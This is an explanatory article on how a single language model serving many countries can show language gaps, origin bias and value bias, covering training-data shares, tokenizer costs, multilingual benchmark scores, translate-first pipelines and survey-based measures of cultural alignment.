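# Cultural and regional bias when one language model makes decisions across global markets

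## What it means for one model to decide across many countries

A language model is a computer program that predicts what comes next in a text. Its developer trains it on very large amounts of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions. Companies use such models to read documents and messages and act on their contents. A company that operates in thirty countries can send the same kind of work from all thirty to one model. The model shows cultural or regional bias if it serves some countries, languages or cultures worse than others, or judges them by standards that are not theirs.

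Suppose a company runs an online marketplace, makes small loans to its sellers and hosts comments under each product. One morning its model handles three cases. In Lagos, a fabric trader asks for 400,000 naira to restock, and her file holds eleven months of sales, a bank statement and a short note in English with some Yoruba. Sixteen days after delivery, a customer in Osaka writes in Japanese to ask for a refund on a rice cooker that arrived with a dented lid. The shop's limit is fourteen days. In Casablanca, a reader has reported a comment as a threat, but it is a football joke between two friends, written in Moroccan Arabic with Latin letters.

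These people live under different laws and have different ideas of what is polite or fair. The same program judges all of them.

### How developers build a language model

The developer first cuts text into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A word may be one token in English and many in another language. For each position in the text the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the quantity that this stage maximizes, averaged over the training text:

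$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters. Each token adds one term to the sum. If the collection holds a thousand English tokens for every Yoruba one, English supplies a thousand times as many terms, and training fits the parameters mostly to English. Developers can offset this by sampling scarce languages more often, but they can only use text that exists in digital form. The formula also has no term for whether a sentence is true, fair, or typical of the country it describes.

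A model at this stage continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The developer therefore trains it on examples that pair an instruction with a good response, and then on human feedback. To give this feedback, raters see several answers to one question and choose the one they prefer. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes two common ways to use those choices. In one, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In the other, the developer trains the language model directly on the choices. Both methods train the model to reflect the raters' judgement. A rater who has never lived in Morocco, for example, may well prefer the answer that treats the football joke as a threat.

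Some developers also write a document describing how they want a model to behave, and train the model to follow it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, Claude models use the text to produce training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses. Part of the feedback therefore comes from a model applying a written text, so the people who wrote that text are another small group whose judgement spreads to every market.

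Current models combine all of this. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical document that accompanies its release, Anthropic lists public web text, other public and private datasets, and text from other models as training data. Anthropic then trains the model further towards the constitution, and paid workers help by selecting the answers they prefer. Anthropic also states in the card that "Output quality varies by language," which matters to a buyer using the model in thirty countries.

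### How a company turns the model into a decision system

The marketplace pays for access to a model it did not build and adds everything else, starting with instructions. For the loans, it might tell the model to score each application from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of repayment and to disregard religion. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants its models to rank conflicting instructions. OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither the deploying company nor the user can override them. A larger set of defaults, such as tone and level of detail, ranks below those rules, and the company or the user can change them. The marketplace therefore decides much of what the model does in Lagos or Osaka.

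*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) draws a related distinction between the parties whose instructions the model should give weight to, which include the deploying company (the "operator") and the users, and people whose interests deserve weight but who give no instructions. The Osaka customer is a user because he is writing to the model. The Lagos trader and the Casablanca commenter may never write to it. If the trader's sales fell in March because the market burned down, and the file does not mention the fire, she has no way to tell the model. Operators may make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, so a model that follows the constitution will not ask the shop to defend its fourteen-day limit.

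The model receives its instructions and then the case file, and has little else to go on. OpenAI notes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside it. A model scoring the trader's file usually cannot tell whether a loan officer will check the score or a refusal will go out within a second.

The output may be a number, a label or a written answer. If it is a number, the company sets a cutoff score that determines whether the system approves, refuses or removes something. This cutoff can turn a small error into a refusal. Suppose the marketplace lends at 70 and above, and the model misreads informal sales records so that every Lagos file scores four points too low. A trader who should score 90 gets 86 and still receives the loan, but one who should score 72 gets 68 and is refused. The error changes the decision only for Lagos applicants whose correct score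 is at least 70 but below 74. The amount of harm depends on how many applicants fall in that range, and the company can increase or reduce it by moving the cutoff, without changing the model.

For comments, the cutoff works the other way round, since the system removes whatever scores above it. A harmless comment that scores above the cutoff is a false positive, a case wrongly flagged. The refund desk may not use a score at all, in which case the model picks one of three outputs: refund, refuse, or pass to a colleague.

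After the system acts, the person affected may be able to appeal. How much an appeal helps depends on who or what reviews it. If the same model reviews the football joke under the same instructions, it will probably misread it again. A moderator in Dublin who sees only a machine translation is not much more likely to understand the joke.

### Deciding and advising

So far the marketplace's model has made the decisions, with each action determined by how the model's output compares with the cutoff. The company could instead have the model advise a loan officer in Lagos, who would see the score of 68 with a summary and a recommendation, then make the decision herself. She might know that a March gap is common among traders from that market.

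A model that is meant only to advise can end up deciding. An officer with two hundred files a day may accept every recommendation, which in effect leaves the decision to the model. She may also read only the model's English summary of the trader's note, in which case she won't see anything the model failed to understand in the Yoruba part. Many companies would mix the two arrangements, with the model settling the clear cases and sending the doubtful ones to staff. The model then advises on the doubtful cases, but it also decides which cases are doubtful, so if it confidently misreads the Casablanca comment, no person reviews the case. If a refusal goes out even when nobody opens the file, the model is deciding.

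In *Culturally-Grounded Governance for Multilingual Language Models*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) list human oversight as one of four attributes that make a multilingual model trustworthy, along with data quality, dependability and human-centered design. They also argue that marginalized language communities have few ways to hold anyone accountable when a model harms them. Both concerns bear on the choice of human reviewers, because a reviewer who cannot read the language of a case can approve the model's decision but can hardly correct it.

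### WEIRD societies and low-resource languages

Two terms recur in research on these problems, and both are looser than they look.

WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. The label comes from a review by Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), *The weirdest people in the world?* They objected that researchers routinely generalized to "people" from the samples in leading psychology journals, 96% of which came from countries with 12% of the world's population. They then compared populations on matters that researchers had mostly assumed to be universal, including visual illusions, fairness and styles of reasoning, and found that WEIRD subjects were often outliers. They still expected human populations to have much of their psychology in common, and they took no position on what causes the differences.

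The same concern applies to language models. A developer that draws its text and raters heavily from a few societies may build a model that treats those societies' habits as universal. But the 2010 review set personal values aside because researchers already expected them to vary between societies. Anyone who calls a model's values WEIRD can therefore take the label and the sampling argument from the review, but still needs separate evidence about values. A society can also have some of the five WEIRD traits without the others. Japan is educated, industrialized, rich and democratic without being Western, so a test that compares "the West" with "the rest" groups it with Nigeria and may miss what is particular to either country.

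A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training, however many people speak it. Labelled data are examples to which people have attached the right answer, such as comments marked "threat" or "harmless". Stanford HAI's white paper *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) adds that the existing text may also represent the language and its speakers badly, and gives Swahili and Burmese as examples. Quechua, which has millions of speakers in South America, is also called low-resource in the literature examined by *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024). The review covered 150 papers that use the term and found that their definitions drew on four different things: political and economic standing, people and digital access, the existing data and tools, and the community's own say in what gets built.

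Researchers therefore apply the label "low-resource" very loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, an index of the resources available for 8,168 languages, found that it had been applied to 1,073 languages, with from a few hundred to over a billion speakers. A language can also stop being low-resource, as *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) points out, using Arabic as its example. Japanese and Arabic both rank among the best-resourced languages in Massoud and Ahmadi's index, yet researchers describe Arabic dialects as low-resource. The Casablanca comment is in a dialect, and in a script that formal Arabic does not use. If a supplier lists "Arabic" among its supported languages, the marketplace learns very little about how well the model handles that comment. For the Lagos case, *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian low-resource languages,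 warns against treating such languages as if they were all alike, since they differ in word structure, accent marks and available tools.

### Three biases that need three tests

The marketplace's model could pass for fair on one measure and fail badly on another, because "bias" here covers three separate faults.

The Casablanca comment shows the language gap, which is the difference in a model's accuracy or answer quality between English and another language on the same task. The model's standard for threats may match a Moroccan moderator's, and the commenter's name may have no effect, but the comment is still removed because the model failed to interpret it correctly. To measure the gap, the company needs to compare the share of comments the model classifies correctly in English and in Moroccan Arabic, using comparable comments correctly labeled by people who speak each language well.

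Origin bias occurs when a name, script, language or country changes a decision although the facts that should decide it are the same. It can appear even when the model understands everything. Suppose the Yoruba sentence is removed from the trader's file, so that all of it is in plain English, and only her name is changed, from Folasade Adeyemi to Sarah Thompson. If the score rises from 68 to 73, the loan decision depends on her name. The test is to run many such pairs and count the changed decisions. It doesn't require knowing whether either trader would have repaid, because the two scores should match whatever the right score is. This makes the test easier to run, though someone must first settle which facts should count. Swapping a name is easy to defend, but swapping Nigeria for Japan also changes the currency, the law and the cost of collecting a debt, and a lender may have good reason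 to respond to those.

The model has no difficulty with the Japanese in the Osaka message, and a different name on it would not change the decision. But the instructions allow "a fair exception" to the fourteen-day limit, so the model must judge whether a lid that arrived dented excuses a two-day delay. People can disagree about how far a stated rule should bend, and societies may differ too. Value bias means that a model's answers are closer to the surveyed values of some societies than of others. There is no answer key for this, and swapping names will not reveal it. The company needs to know what people in each market think, which is why researchers use sources such as the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of representative national samples. A model that matches Japanese answers on a questionnaire might still handle the rice cooker refund in a way that few people in Osaka would call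 fair, so the refund decisions also need to be checked against local judgement.

A language gap and origin bias can also occur together, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose the company translates the trader's entire file into Yoruba and her score drops. The model may have misread the Yoruba, which is a language gap, or read it correctly and marked her down for using it, which is origin bias. To check, the company could have the model extract her monthly sales, existing debts and requested amount from both versions. If the Yoruba version yields wrong figures, better language data or a good translation may repair the score. If the figures match but the scores still differ, misread figures cannot explain the drop, and more Yoruba training data may not help her.

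## Why models work worse in some languages, and by how much

If the model takes the wrong sales figures from the Yoruba version of the trader's file, the cause is probably how its developer trained it. The developer had little Yoruba text, a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that splits Yoruba words into more pieces than English ones, and instruction data written mostly in English. The resulting language gap has almost closed on standard tests in the strongest models since 2025. It is wider in cheaper models, and nobody has measured it for most of the world's languages.

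### Shares of training text

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, counted how much of the usual training material is in African languages. Wikipedia has active editions in 341 languages, 53 of them African. English accounts for just over 10% of its 65 million articles and German for 4.6%, while the 53 African editions together hold less than 5%. African languages have an even smaller share of FineWeb2, a public collection of more than four billion web documents that developers use to train models in languages other than English. Russian makes up 13.3% of the documents and French about 7%, while African languages, of which there are over 2,000, make up less than 0.5%.

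The African share is also uneven. Afrikaans ranks second among African languages in both collections, ahead of Swahili, which has far more speakers. Moroccan Arabic, the language of the Casablanca comment, ranks first in FineWeb2. However, software sorted those pages by language, and Azime and colleagues warn that such counts depend heavily on which software is used. A program that mistakes some formal Arabic for Moroccan would inflate the figure.

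FineWeb2 leaves out English, so it can't show how much English outweighs other languages. The blog post *Checking in on multilingual large language models* puts the training text of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at roughly 93% English. In a sum with one term per token, all other languages together would then supply roughly 7% of the terms.

### How the tokenizer splits words

The developer builds the tokenizer before training the model, usually with a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single bytes, the small units in which computers store text. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common English words get a token each, but the tokenizer has to split words that rarely appear in the sample into fragments.

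A customer in Addis Ababa might write ገንዘቤን መልሱልኝ (*genzeben melisulign*), "Give me my money back." The English sentence takes five tokens, one for each of its very common words. The Amharic sentence has only two words, but they contain ten letters, and each Ethiopic letter takes three bytes. A tokenizer not trained on any Amharic would need 31 tokens, one per byte, including the space. Real tokenizers need fewer. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 used an average of 8.97 tokens per Amharic word, against 1.22 per English word. At that rate, the Amharic sentence takes about 18 tokens, between three and four times as many as the English one.

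Somide's own figure for Amharic is higher, at 7.36 times English, because it divides one per-word average by the other. Amharic often puts into one word what English spreads over several, as the example shows, so the ratio probably overstates the cost of saying the same thing. If a translation needs seven Amharic words for every ten English ones, the multiple drops to about 5.2. For Yoruba, which has many short words, the error could run the other way. *Inherited Weights* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing total tokens for the same text:

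$$P_\tau(\ell) = \frac{N_\tau(\ell)}{N_\tau(\mathrm{en})}$$

Here $N_\tau(\ell)$ is the number of tokens that tokenizer $\tau$ needs for a text in language $\ell$, and $N_\tau(\mathrm{en})$ is the number for the English version. The result is called the premium, and a premium of 2 means twice as many tokens as English. The text was 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The choice of translation affects the premium a little, since two Brazilian Portuguese versions gave 1.22 and 1.15 under the same tokenizer.

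Providers charge by the token, so the premium raises the bill. Somide priced a service that handles a million queries a month, each with a thousand words of input and a thousand of output. On the GPT-5 tokenizer it would cost about $183,000 a year in English, $339,000 in Yoruba and $1.35 million in Amharic, though these totals rest on the same per-word averages. Models also write one token at a time, so a hundred-word answer takes about seven times as long to produce in Amharic as in English. The context window, which is the number of tokens a model can take in at once, also holds less text in some languages. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words, 57,000 Yoruba words or 14,000 Amharic words. The trader's loan file would fit in any of the three languages, but a customer's full history plus a policy manual might not.

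Tokenization premiums have fallen, but not for every language or script. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed 19 times as many tokens as English with the tokenizer of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the extreme case among older systems. By Somide's per-word measure, Amharic needed 9.68 times as many tokens as English on the GPT-3.5 tokenizer, 7.36 times as many on GPT-5's, and 2.47 times as many on that of Gemma 4, a Google model with downloadable weights. N'Ko, a West African script, stayed close to nine times the English count on all of them.

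Developers can't simply fix this for every language at once, because space in a fixed vocabulary that goes to one language is unavailable to others. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) kept its vocabulary the same size as that of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and tripled the sample text for 44 languages that still did worse than under GPT-4o. Thirty-three languages then moved ahead of GPT-4o, but eight others fell behind it, including Greek, Korean and Polish. A version with 524,288 entries, more than twice as many, beat GPT-4o's tokenizer on 203 of the 204 languages, but a larger vocabulary also adds parameters to the model.

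A company can measure token counts itself instead of waiting for published figures. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) measured the unpublished tokenizer of recent Claude models by sending sentences to Anthropic's free token-counting service. The marketplace could do the same with a few hundred of its own messages before it sets a budget for Ethiopia.

### What carries over from English

Recent models answer university-level questions in Yoruba almost as well as in English, even though Yoruba text alone would teach them very little about a subject like anatomy. Most of that knowledge must have come from text in other languages, an effect researchers call transfer. Transfer is possible because a model uses the same parameters for every language. Words for the same thing appear in similar contexts across languages, so the model learns to represent them similarly, and a fact learned from English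 text can help it answer a question in Yoruba.

Transfer works better between languages that have a lot in common. Azime and colleagues ranked African languages by how ready they are for safety testing, and put all but one of the languages missing from a standard 200-language translation set in the lowest group. They made an exception for Nigerian Pidgin, partly because it is a creole that benefits strongly from transfer. Much of its vocabulary comes from English.

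Some models also appear to do part of their work in a form close to English. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied Meta's Llama 2 models by converting the internal state after each layer into the word it was closest to. When they prompted a model to translate the French *fleur* into Chinese, the state in the middle layers was closest to the English "flower" before the last layers produced the Chinese word. The researchers suggested that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English than to other languages, not that it writes an English sentence and then translates it. Llama 2's training text was overwhelmingly English, so a model trained on a more even mix of languages may lean less toward English.

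In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) had five models answer the same advice questions in six languages, translated all the answers into English, and used another model to judge which culture each answer reflected. In most cases it picked the culture associated with the language of the question, although the questions contained no cultural cues. A simple "think in English, then translate" account would struggle to explain this. The knowledge may be largely shared across languages, while the language of the question still affects which parts of it the model uses. A seller who asks for business advice in Hindi may get both different and worse advice than one who asks in English.

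### Instruction and safety training

If the examples and ratings that teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests are mostly in English, how reliably it does so in other languages also depends on how well that training carries over.

Two of the models Jain and Chopra studied show how much this later training matters. Sarvam-m, which an Indian company adapted for use in India, and Magistral, from the French company Mistral, both began as the same base model and were then trained further. Sarvam-m answered better in English and Hindi, and Magistral in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Since they started with the same knowledge, the difference must come from what their developers did afterwards.

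The shortage extends to safety tests. Azime and colleagues report that most safety research has concentrated on English. They assessed which African languages could support a safety benchmark and placed only 58 above the lowest of four groups. For the other two thousand or so, a developer would have to collect basic text and find people to label it before testing whether a model recognizes a threat.

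### What Global-MMLU changed

For years developers measured the language gap mainly with translations of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in English with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. These were often machine translations, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model did not know the language or that the translation had garbled the question. The questions had also been written for Americans.

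Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) worked on both problems in *Global MMLU*. They used Google Translate to put the exam into 41 languages. Professionals then translated or edited questions in 14 of those languages, and volunteers translated questions in another 11. The remaining 16 are still machine output. The professional editors changed 38.5% of the questions they worked on, which gives an idea of how noisy the earlier tests were.

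To deal with the American slant, 200 reviewers went through 2,850 of the questions, fifty from each subject. They marked 28% as culturally sensitive, meaning that a correct answer required knowledge of a particular culture, place or dialect. The share was 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and mathematics. Of the culture labels, 86.5% were Western. Of the region labels, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe.

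Singh and colleagues ranked fourteen models in each language, first on a general sample of questions, then separately on the culturally neutral and culturally sensitive ones. Compared with the general sample, the models' changes in rank added up to an average of 3.7 places per language on the neutral questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones. So a buyer who picks a model by its overall score may get one that owes its lead to knowing more about the United States.

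On the full set of questions, models did better on the culturally sensitive ones than on the neutral ones, because the neutral group has more of the difficult medical and scientific questions. In a smaller version with equal numbers of both kinds, models did better on the neutral questions. Scores for low-resource languages also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 6.37 points on neutral questions, against 3.21 for high-resource languages.

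Global-MMLU contains no new questions, though. It shows which questions depend on American knowledge, but it cannot show what a model knows about Lagos.

### The gap in late 2026

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives Global-MMLU results for its current models in fifteen languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. The 2025 version of the page has a similar table for older models. Small changes between the two tables mean little because the test conditions differ, but most of the changes are larger.

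| Language | Opus 4 (2025 table) | Fable 5.2 (2026 table) | Haiku 3.5 (2025 table) | Haiku 5.5 (2026 table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 99.8% | 94.6% | 98.1% |
| Japanese | 96.2% | 99.5% | 90.8% | 97.4% |
| Arabic | 96.9% | 99.6% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 99.4% | 80.1% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 99.2% | 72.9% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 99.2% | 64.7% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 98.5% | 46.1% | 87.0% |

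Opus 4 and Fable 5.2 were the strongest models in their tables. The strongest model now has almost no gap between English and other languages on this test, even Yoruba. Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, does better in Yoruba than Opus 4 did a year earlier, but its Yoruba score is still 13% lower than its English score. That gap matters because a company that moderates millions of comments has a strong financial reason to choose the cheap model.

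Reporting a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score also makes the gap look smaller than it is for the people affected. If a model answers 94% of questions correctly in English and keeps 98.5% of that score in Yoruba, it answers 92.6% correctly in Yoruba. Its error rate rises from 6% to 7.4%, an increase of almost a quarter. If a cheaper model scores 88% in English and keeps 87% of that in Yoruba, its error rate nearly doubles, from 12% to about 23%.

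Developers' system cards tend to give average scores across languages. Anthropic began reporting a comparison between English and low-resource languages in its cards only in February 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reports an average of 94.0% across 42 languages on Global-MMLU. An average of 94.0% could hide a score of 60% in one language if the model averaged about 94.8% in the other 41.

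OpenAI's models have moved in the same direction. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports scores on easy school science questions that OpenAI and its partners translated into five African languages. In Amharic, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 6.1% right, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4o got 71.4%. In Yoruba the score rose from 27.3% to 65.8%, and in English from 80.3% to 94.8%. Progress since then has been uneven. According to Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, the reasoning version of GPT-5, released in 2025, was slightly better than OpenAI's earlier o3 model in Yoruba, Swahili and Hindi but slightly worse in Arabic, French and Spanish.

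### African, South Asian and Indigenous languages

Tests built for particular regions cover more kinds of work than a multiple-choice exam. AfroBench-Lite, for example, has seven tasks in fourteen African languages. The strongest model in Azime and colleagues' results is GPT-4.1, from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the differences between tasks are still informative.

| Task (GPT-4.1) | English | African languages, average | Difference |
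|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing what a user wants | 87.8 | 84.4 | 3.4 |
| Sorting text by topic | 89.7 | 84.8 | 4.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 73.9 | 64.8 | 9.1 |
| Exam knowledge | 71.4 | 60.2 | 11.2 |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another | 88.5 | 67.5 | 21.0 |
| Mathematics | 82.4 | 59.9 | 22.5 |

A model can apparently route a Hausa message to the right department long before it can reason reliably about its contents. Sorting the marketplace's support messages well would be poor evidence that the same model can assess a loan file, which requires arithmetic and inference. Translation into African languages, the seventh task, was even harder, because the model has to write the language as well as understand it.

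Results are much better for the large South Asian languages. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 averages 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Punjabi. But India's constitution recognizes 22 languages, and MILU doesn't cover some of them, such as Santali and Maithili.

Evidence on Indigenous languages is thinner. In older results that Azime and colleagues compiled by region, GPT-4o answered 80.7% of reading questions correctly in the languages of the Americas and Oceania, compared with 77.0% for Africa, 84.7% for South Asia and 87.2% for western, northern and southern Europe. A company can't work out from a single figure for the Americas and Oceania how the model would handle Quechua. Some languages have no scores at all. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) proposes testing current models, including GPT-6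 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia. It also proposes checking whether translation systems produce genuine words in these languages or slip into another language they handle better.

### Open-ended questions

Jain and Chopra studied how models handle the kind of advice people ask for, since customers rarely send multiple-choice questions. They took the English queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, removed programming problems, and grouped the rest by subject. They used the groups to write twenty questions on subjects such as health, business and education, then had them translated into Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese.

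Five models answered every question ten times in each of the six languages, for a total of 6,000 answers. Another model, Cohere's Command A, graded each answer from 1 to 5. All five models did best in English. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than in English, Chinese and Portuguese. For each model, the researchers ran a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of scores could come from the same distribution. The test statistic ranged from 611 to 929. If there were no real difference, the chance of such a result would be below 1 in 10¹²⁸.

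That number is less impressive than it looks, because ten answers to the same question are not ten independent observations, and there were only twenty questions. The test also shows only that a difference exists, not how large it is.

To check whether the grader was marking answers down just for being in Hindi, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, even when graded in Hindi, so the Hindi answers probably were worse. The five models tested were all small or medium-sized, with downloadable weights, and none was as strong as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The study is therefore better evidence about models a company might run cheaply on its own machines than about the best available.

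### Why translated tests can understate the gap

The near-perfect scores in the 2026 table come from multiple-choice questions written in clean, standard text. The Casablanca commenter, however, writes Moroccan Arabic in Latin letters, with digits for sounds that the Latin alphabet lacks. Anthropic advises customers to submit text in its native script for the best results, but a moderation system has to handle whatever script people use with their friends.

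A model's accuracy in a language also depends on what knowledge the question tests. A model can answer a Yoruba question about American law by drawing on what it learned in English. It would have a harder time with a question about how Lagos traders keep their accounts if hardly anyone has written about that in any language. INCLUDE, a test in 44 languages, uses questions from regional school and professional exams instead of translated ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 averaged 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global-MMLU. The two tests have different questions and languages, so the lower score may only mean that INCLUDE is harder. The INCLUDE score still suggests that the strongest models can answer many questions that weren't translated from an American exam.

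Anthropic also ran the models in its 2026 table at the highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length before answering and work out an unfamiliar sentence in steps. A company that needs a decision on each comment within a second will use a lower setting, where the gap between languages may be different.

Translation can also exaggerate the gap, since a badly translated question may no longer have a right answer. For the sixteen machine-translated languages in Global-MMLU, part of any shortfall may be caused by errors in Google Translate's output.

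### Translating everything into English first

If models work best in English, a company could translate each message into English, let the model decide, and translate the reply back. In Jain and Chopra's check on their grader, English answers translated into Hindi did better than answers written in Hindi, which offers some support for this approach.

Direct comparisons of scores with and without translation show mixed results. The leaderboard site Wizwand lists both for gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in *Multilingual Language Understanding on MMLU ProX-Lite*. Full translation raised the score from 74.1 to 77.8 in Arabic and from 73.9 to 76.3 in Korean, but lowered it from 77.4 to 76.0 in Japanese. German hardly changed. English rose by 0.8 points even though it needs no translation, so differences of about a point are probably noise. The gains in Arabic and Korean are large enough to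 be real, but the loss in Japanese may not be.

Translation also can't recover more than the model loses by working in the original language. On exam questions in Yoruba, that loss is up to 13% of the English score for Haiku 5.5 but only 1.5% for Fable 5.2, and translation mistakes could easily cancel out such a small gain. The case for translating first has therefore become weak for the strongest models, at least in languages they already handle well. For a cheap model and a low-resource language, translating first is worth testing against sending those messages to a better model.

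Models translate into English more reliably than they translate into low-resource languages. *From LLM to NMT* (2024) showed that Claude 3 Opus already beat strong systems such as Google Translate on a quarter of the language pairs tested when it translated into English. Writing good text in a low-resource language is harder, as the African results show. The Lagos loan decision can stay in English, so it needs only translation into English, but answering a customer in Yoruba also requires translating the reply into Yoruba.

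Accuracy scores also don't measure much of the information lost in translation. *Ayọ* is both a Yoruba name and the word for joy, so a translator may render the name of the trader's business partner as "Joy", which then matches no name on the bank statement. The Japanese name 裕子 can be read as Yuko or Hiroko, so the translator has to guess.

Translation can also lose politeness. The Osaka customer may make his request in very humble Japanese, but the model may receive only "I want to return this" and judge him as blunter than he was. When translating the reply into Japanese, the translator must choose a level of politeness with little guidance from the English draft.

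A literal translation of slang can be worse than no translation. If the Casablanca comment says "I'll kill you if you miss the match", the English version keeps the threat but may lose the spelling and teasing tone that mark it as a joke. A model that understood the dialect could have used those cues in the original.

Mistranslated legal terms cause errors that are harder to notice. Japan's Civil Code has a term, *keiyaku futekigō*, for goods that do not conform to the contract, which might well include a jar with a dented lid. If the translator writes "breach of warranty", the model may apply American warranty rules to a sale in Osaka. The company can reduce this risk by giving the model the original message alongside the translation, though it then pays for both sets of tokens.

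## Whose values the models express

A model can read the Osaka refund request correctly and still judge it by a standard that few people in Osaka share. Researchers test for this bias mainly by giving models survey questions that people in many countries have already answered. Most models' answers are closest to those of people in Western Europe and the English-speaking countries. Repeated tests have confirmed this general pattern, but not exactly where each model falls. A model's survey answers are also a poor guide to how it handles a case.

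### From ten survey answers to a point on a map

Most later studies copy or adapt the method used in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023). Tao and colleagues later added GPT-4o, so their results cover five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024.

Their human data come from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. They used the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which two political scientists designed to show how societies' values differ. The questions cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, national priorities, and the qualities people want in children.

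Each answer first becomes a standard score, which shows how far it lies from the human average:

$$z_i = \frac{a_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer to question $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of all human answers to it. If people rate the justifiability of homosexuality at 4 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, an answer of 10 has a standard score of 2.

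A statistical method called principal component analysis finds two weighted sums of the ten scores that capture as much as possible of the variation among respondents. One runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The other runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones. Tao and colleagues rescale both sums to match the published map:

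$$x = 1.81\sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i z_i + 0.38 \qquad y = 1.61\sum_{i=1}^{10} v_i z_i - 0.01$$

The weights $w_i$ and $v_i$ come from the human data alone. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions.

To place a model on the map, the researchers tell it that it is "an average human being" taking a survey, ask one of the ten questions, and request only a number. They repeat this with nine other descriptions, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", put the answers through the same formulas, and average the ten resulting points. The bias with respect to a country is the straight-line distance between the model $m$ and the country $c$:

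$$d = \sqrt{(x_m - x_c)^2 + (y_m - y_c)^2}$$

A model at (3, 0.5) and a country at (−0.5, −1), for example, are $\sqrt{3.5^2 + 1.5^2}$, or about 3.8, apart.

GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and Andorra, at 0.21. It was farthest from Jordan, at 4.10, followed by Libya and Ghana. The average distance across 107 countries and territories was 2.42, and Uruguay was closer than average, at about 1.6. All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-4o was fairly secular and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional.

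The map's two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a model could have the same position as Finland and still answer many of the survey's questions differently from Finns.

Comparing a model with a country usually means comparing one answer with an average of thousands. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, found that GPT-4o and three other models always answered 10, the top of the scale, when asked how justifiable homosexuality is. No country averages 10, because a single lower answer would bring the average down. A model can therefore appear more extreme than any real country.

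Earlier studies had similar findings. In the 2023 preprint *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues gave models psychological tests and found that their answers were unusual by world standards and closest to those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) populations. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, count that work among the early studies that found models' opinions closest to those of the United States and similar countries.

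### Possible causes

Tao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three causes for the models' lean towards self-expression: they asked the questions in English, the training text over-represents some societies, and an American company built the models.

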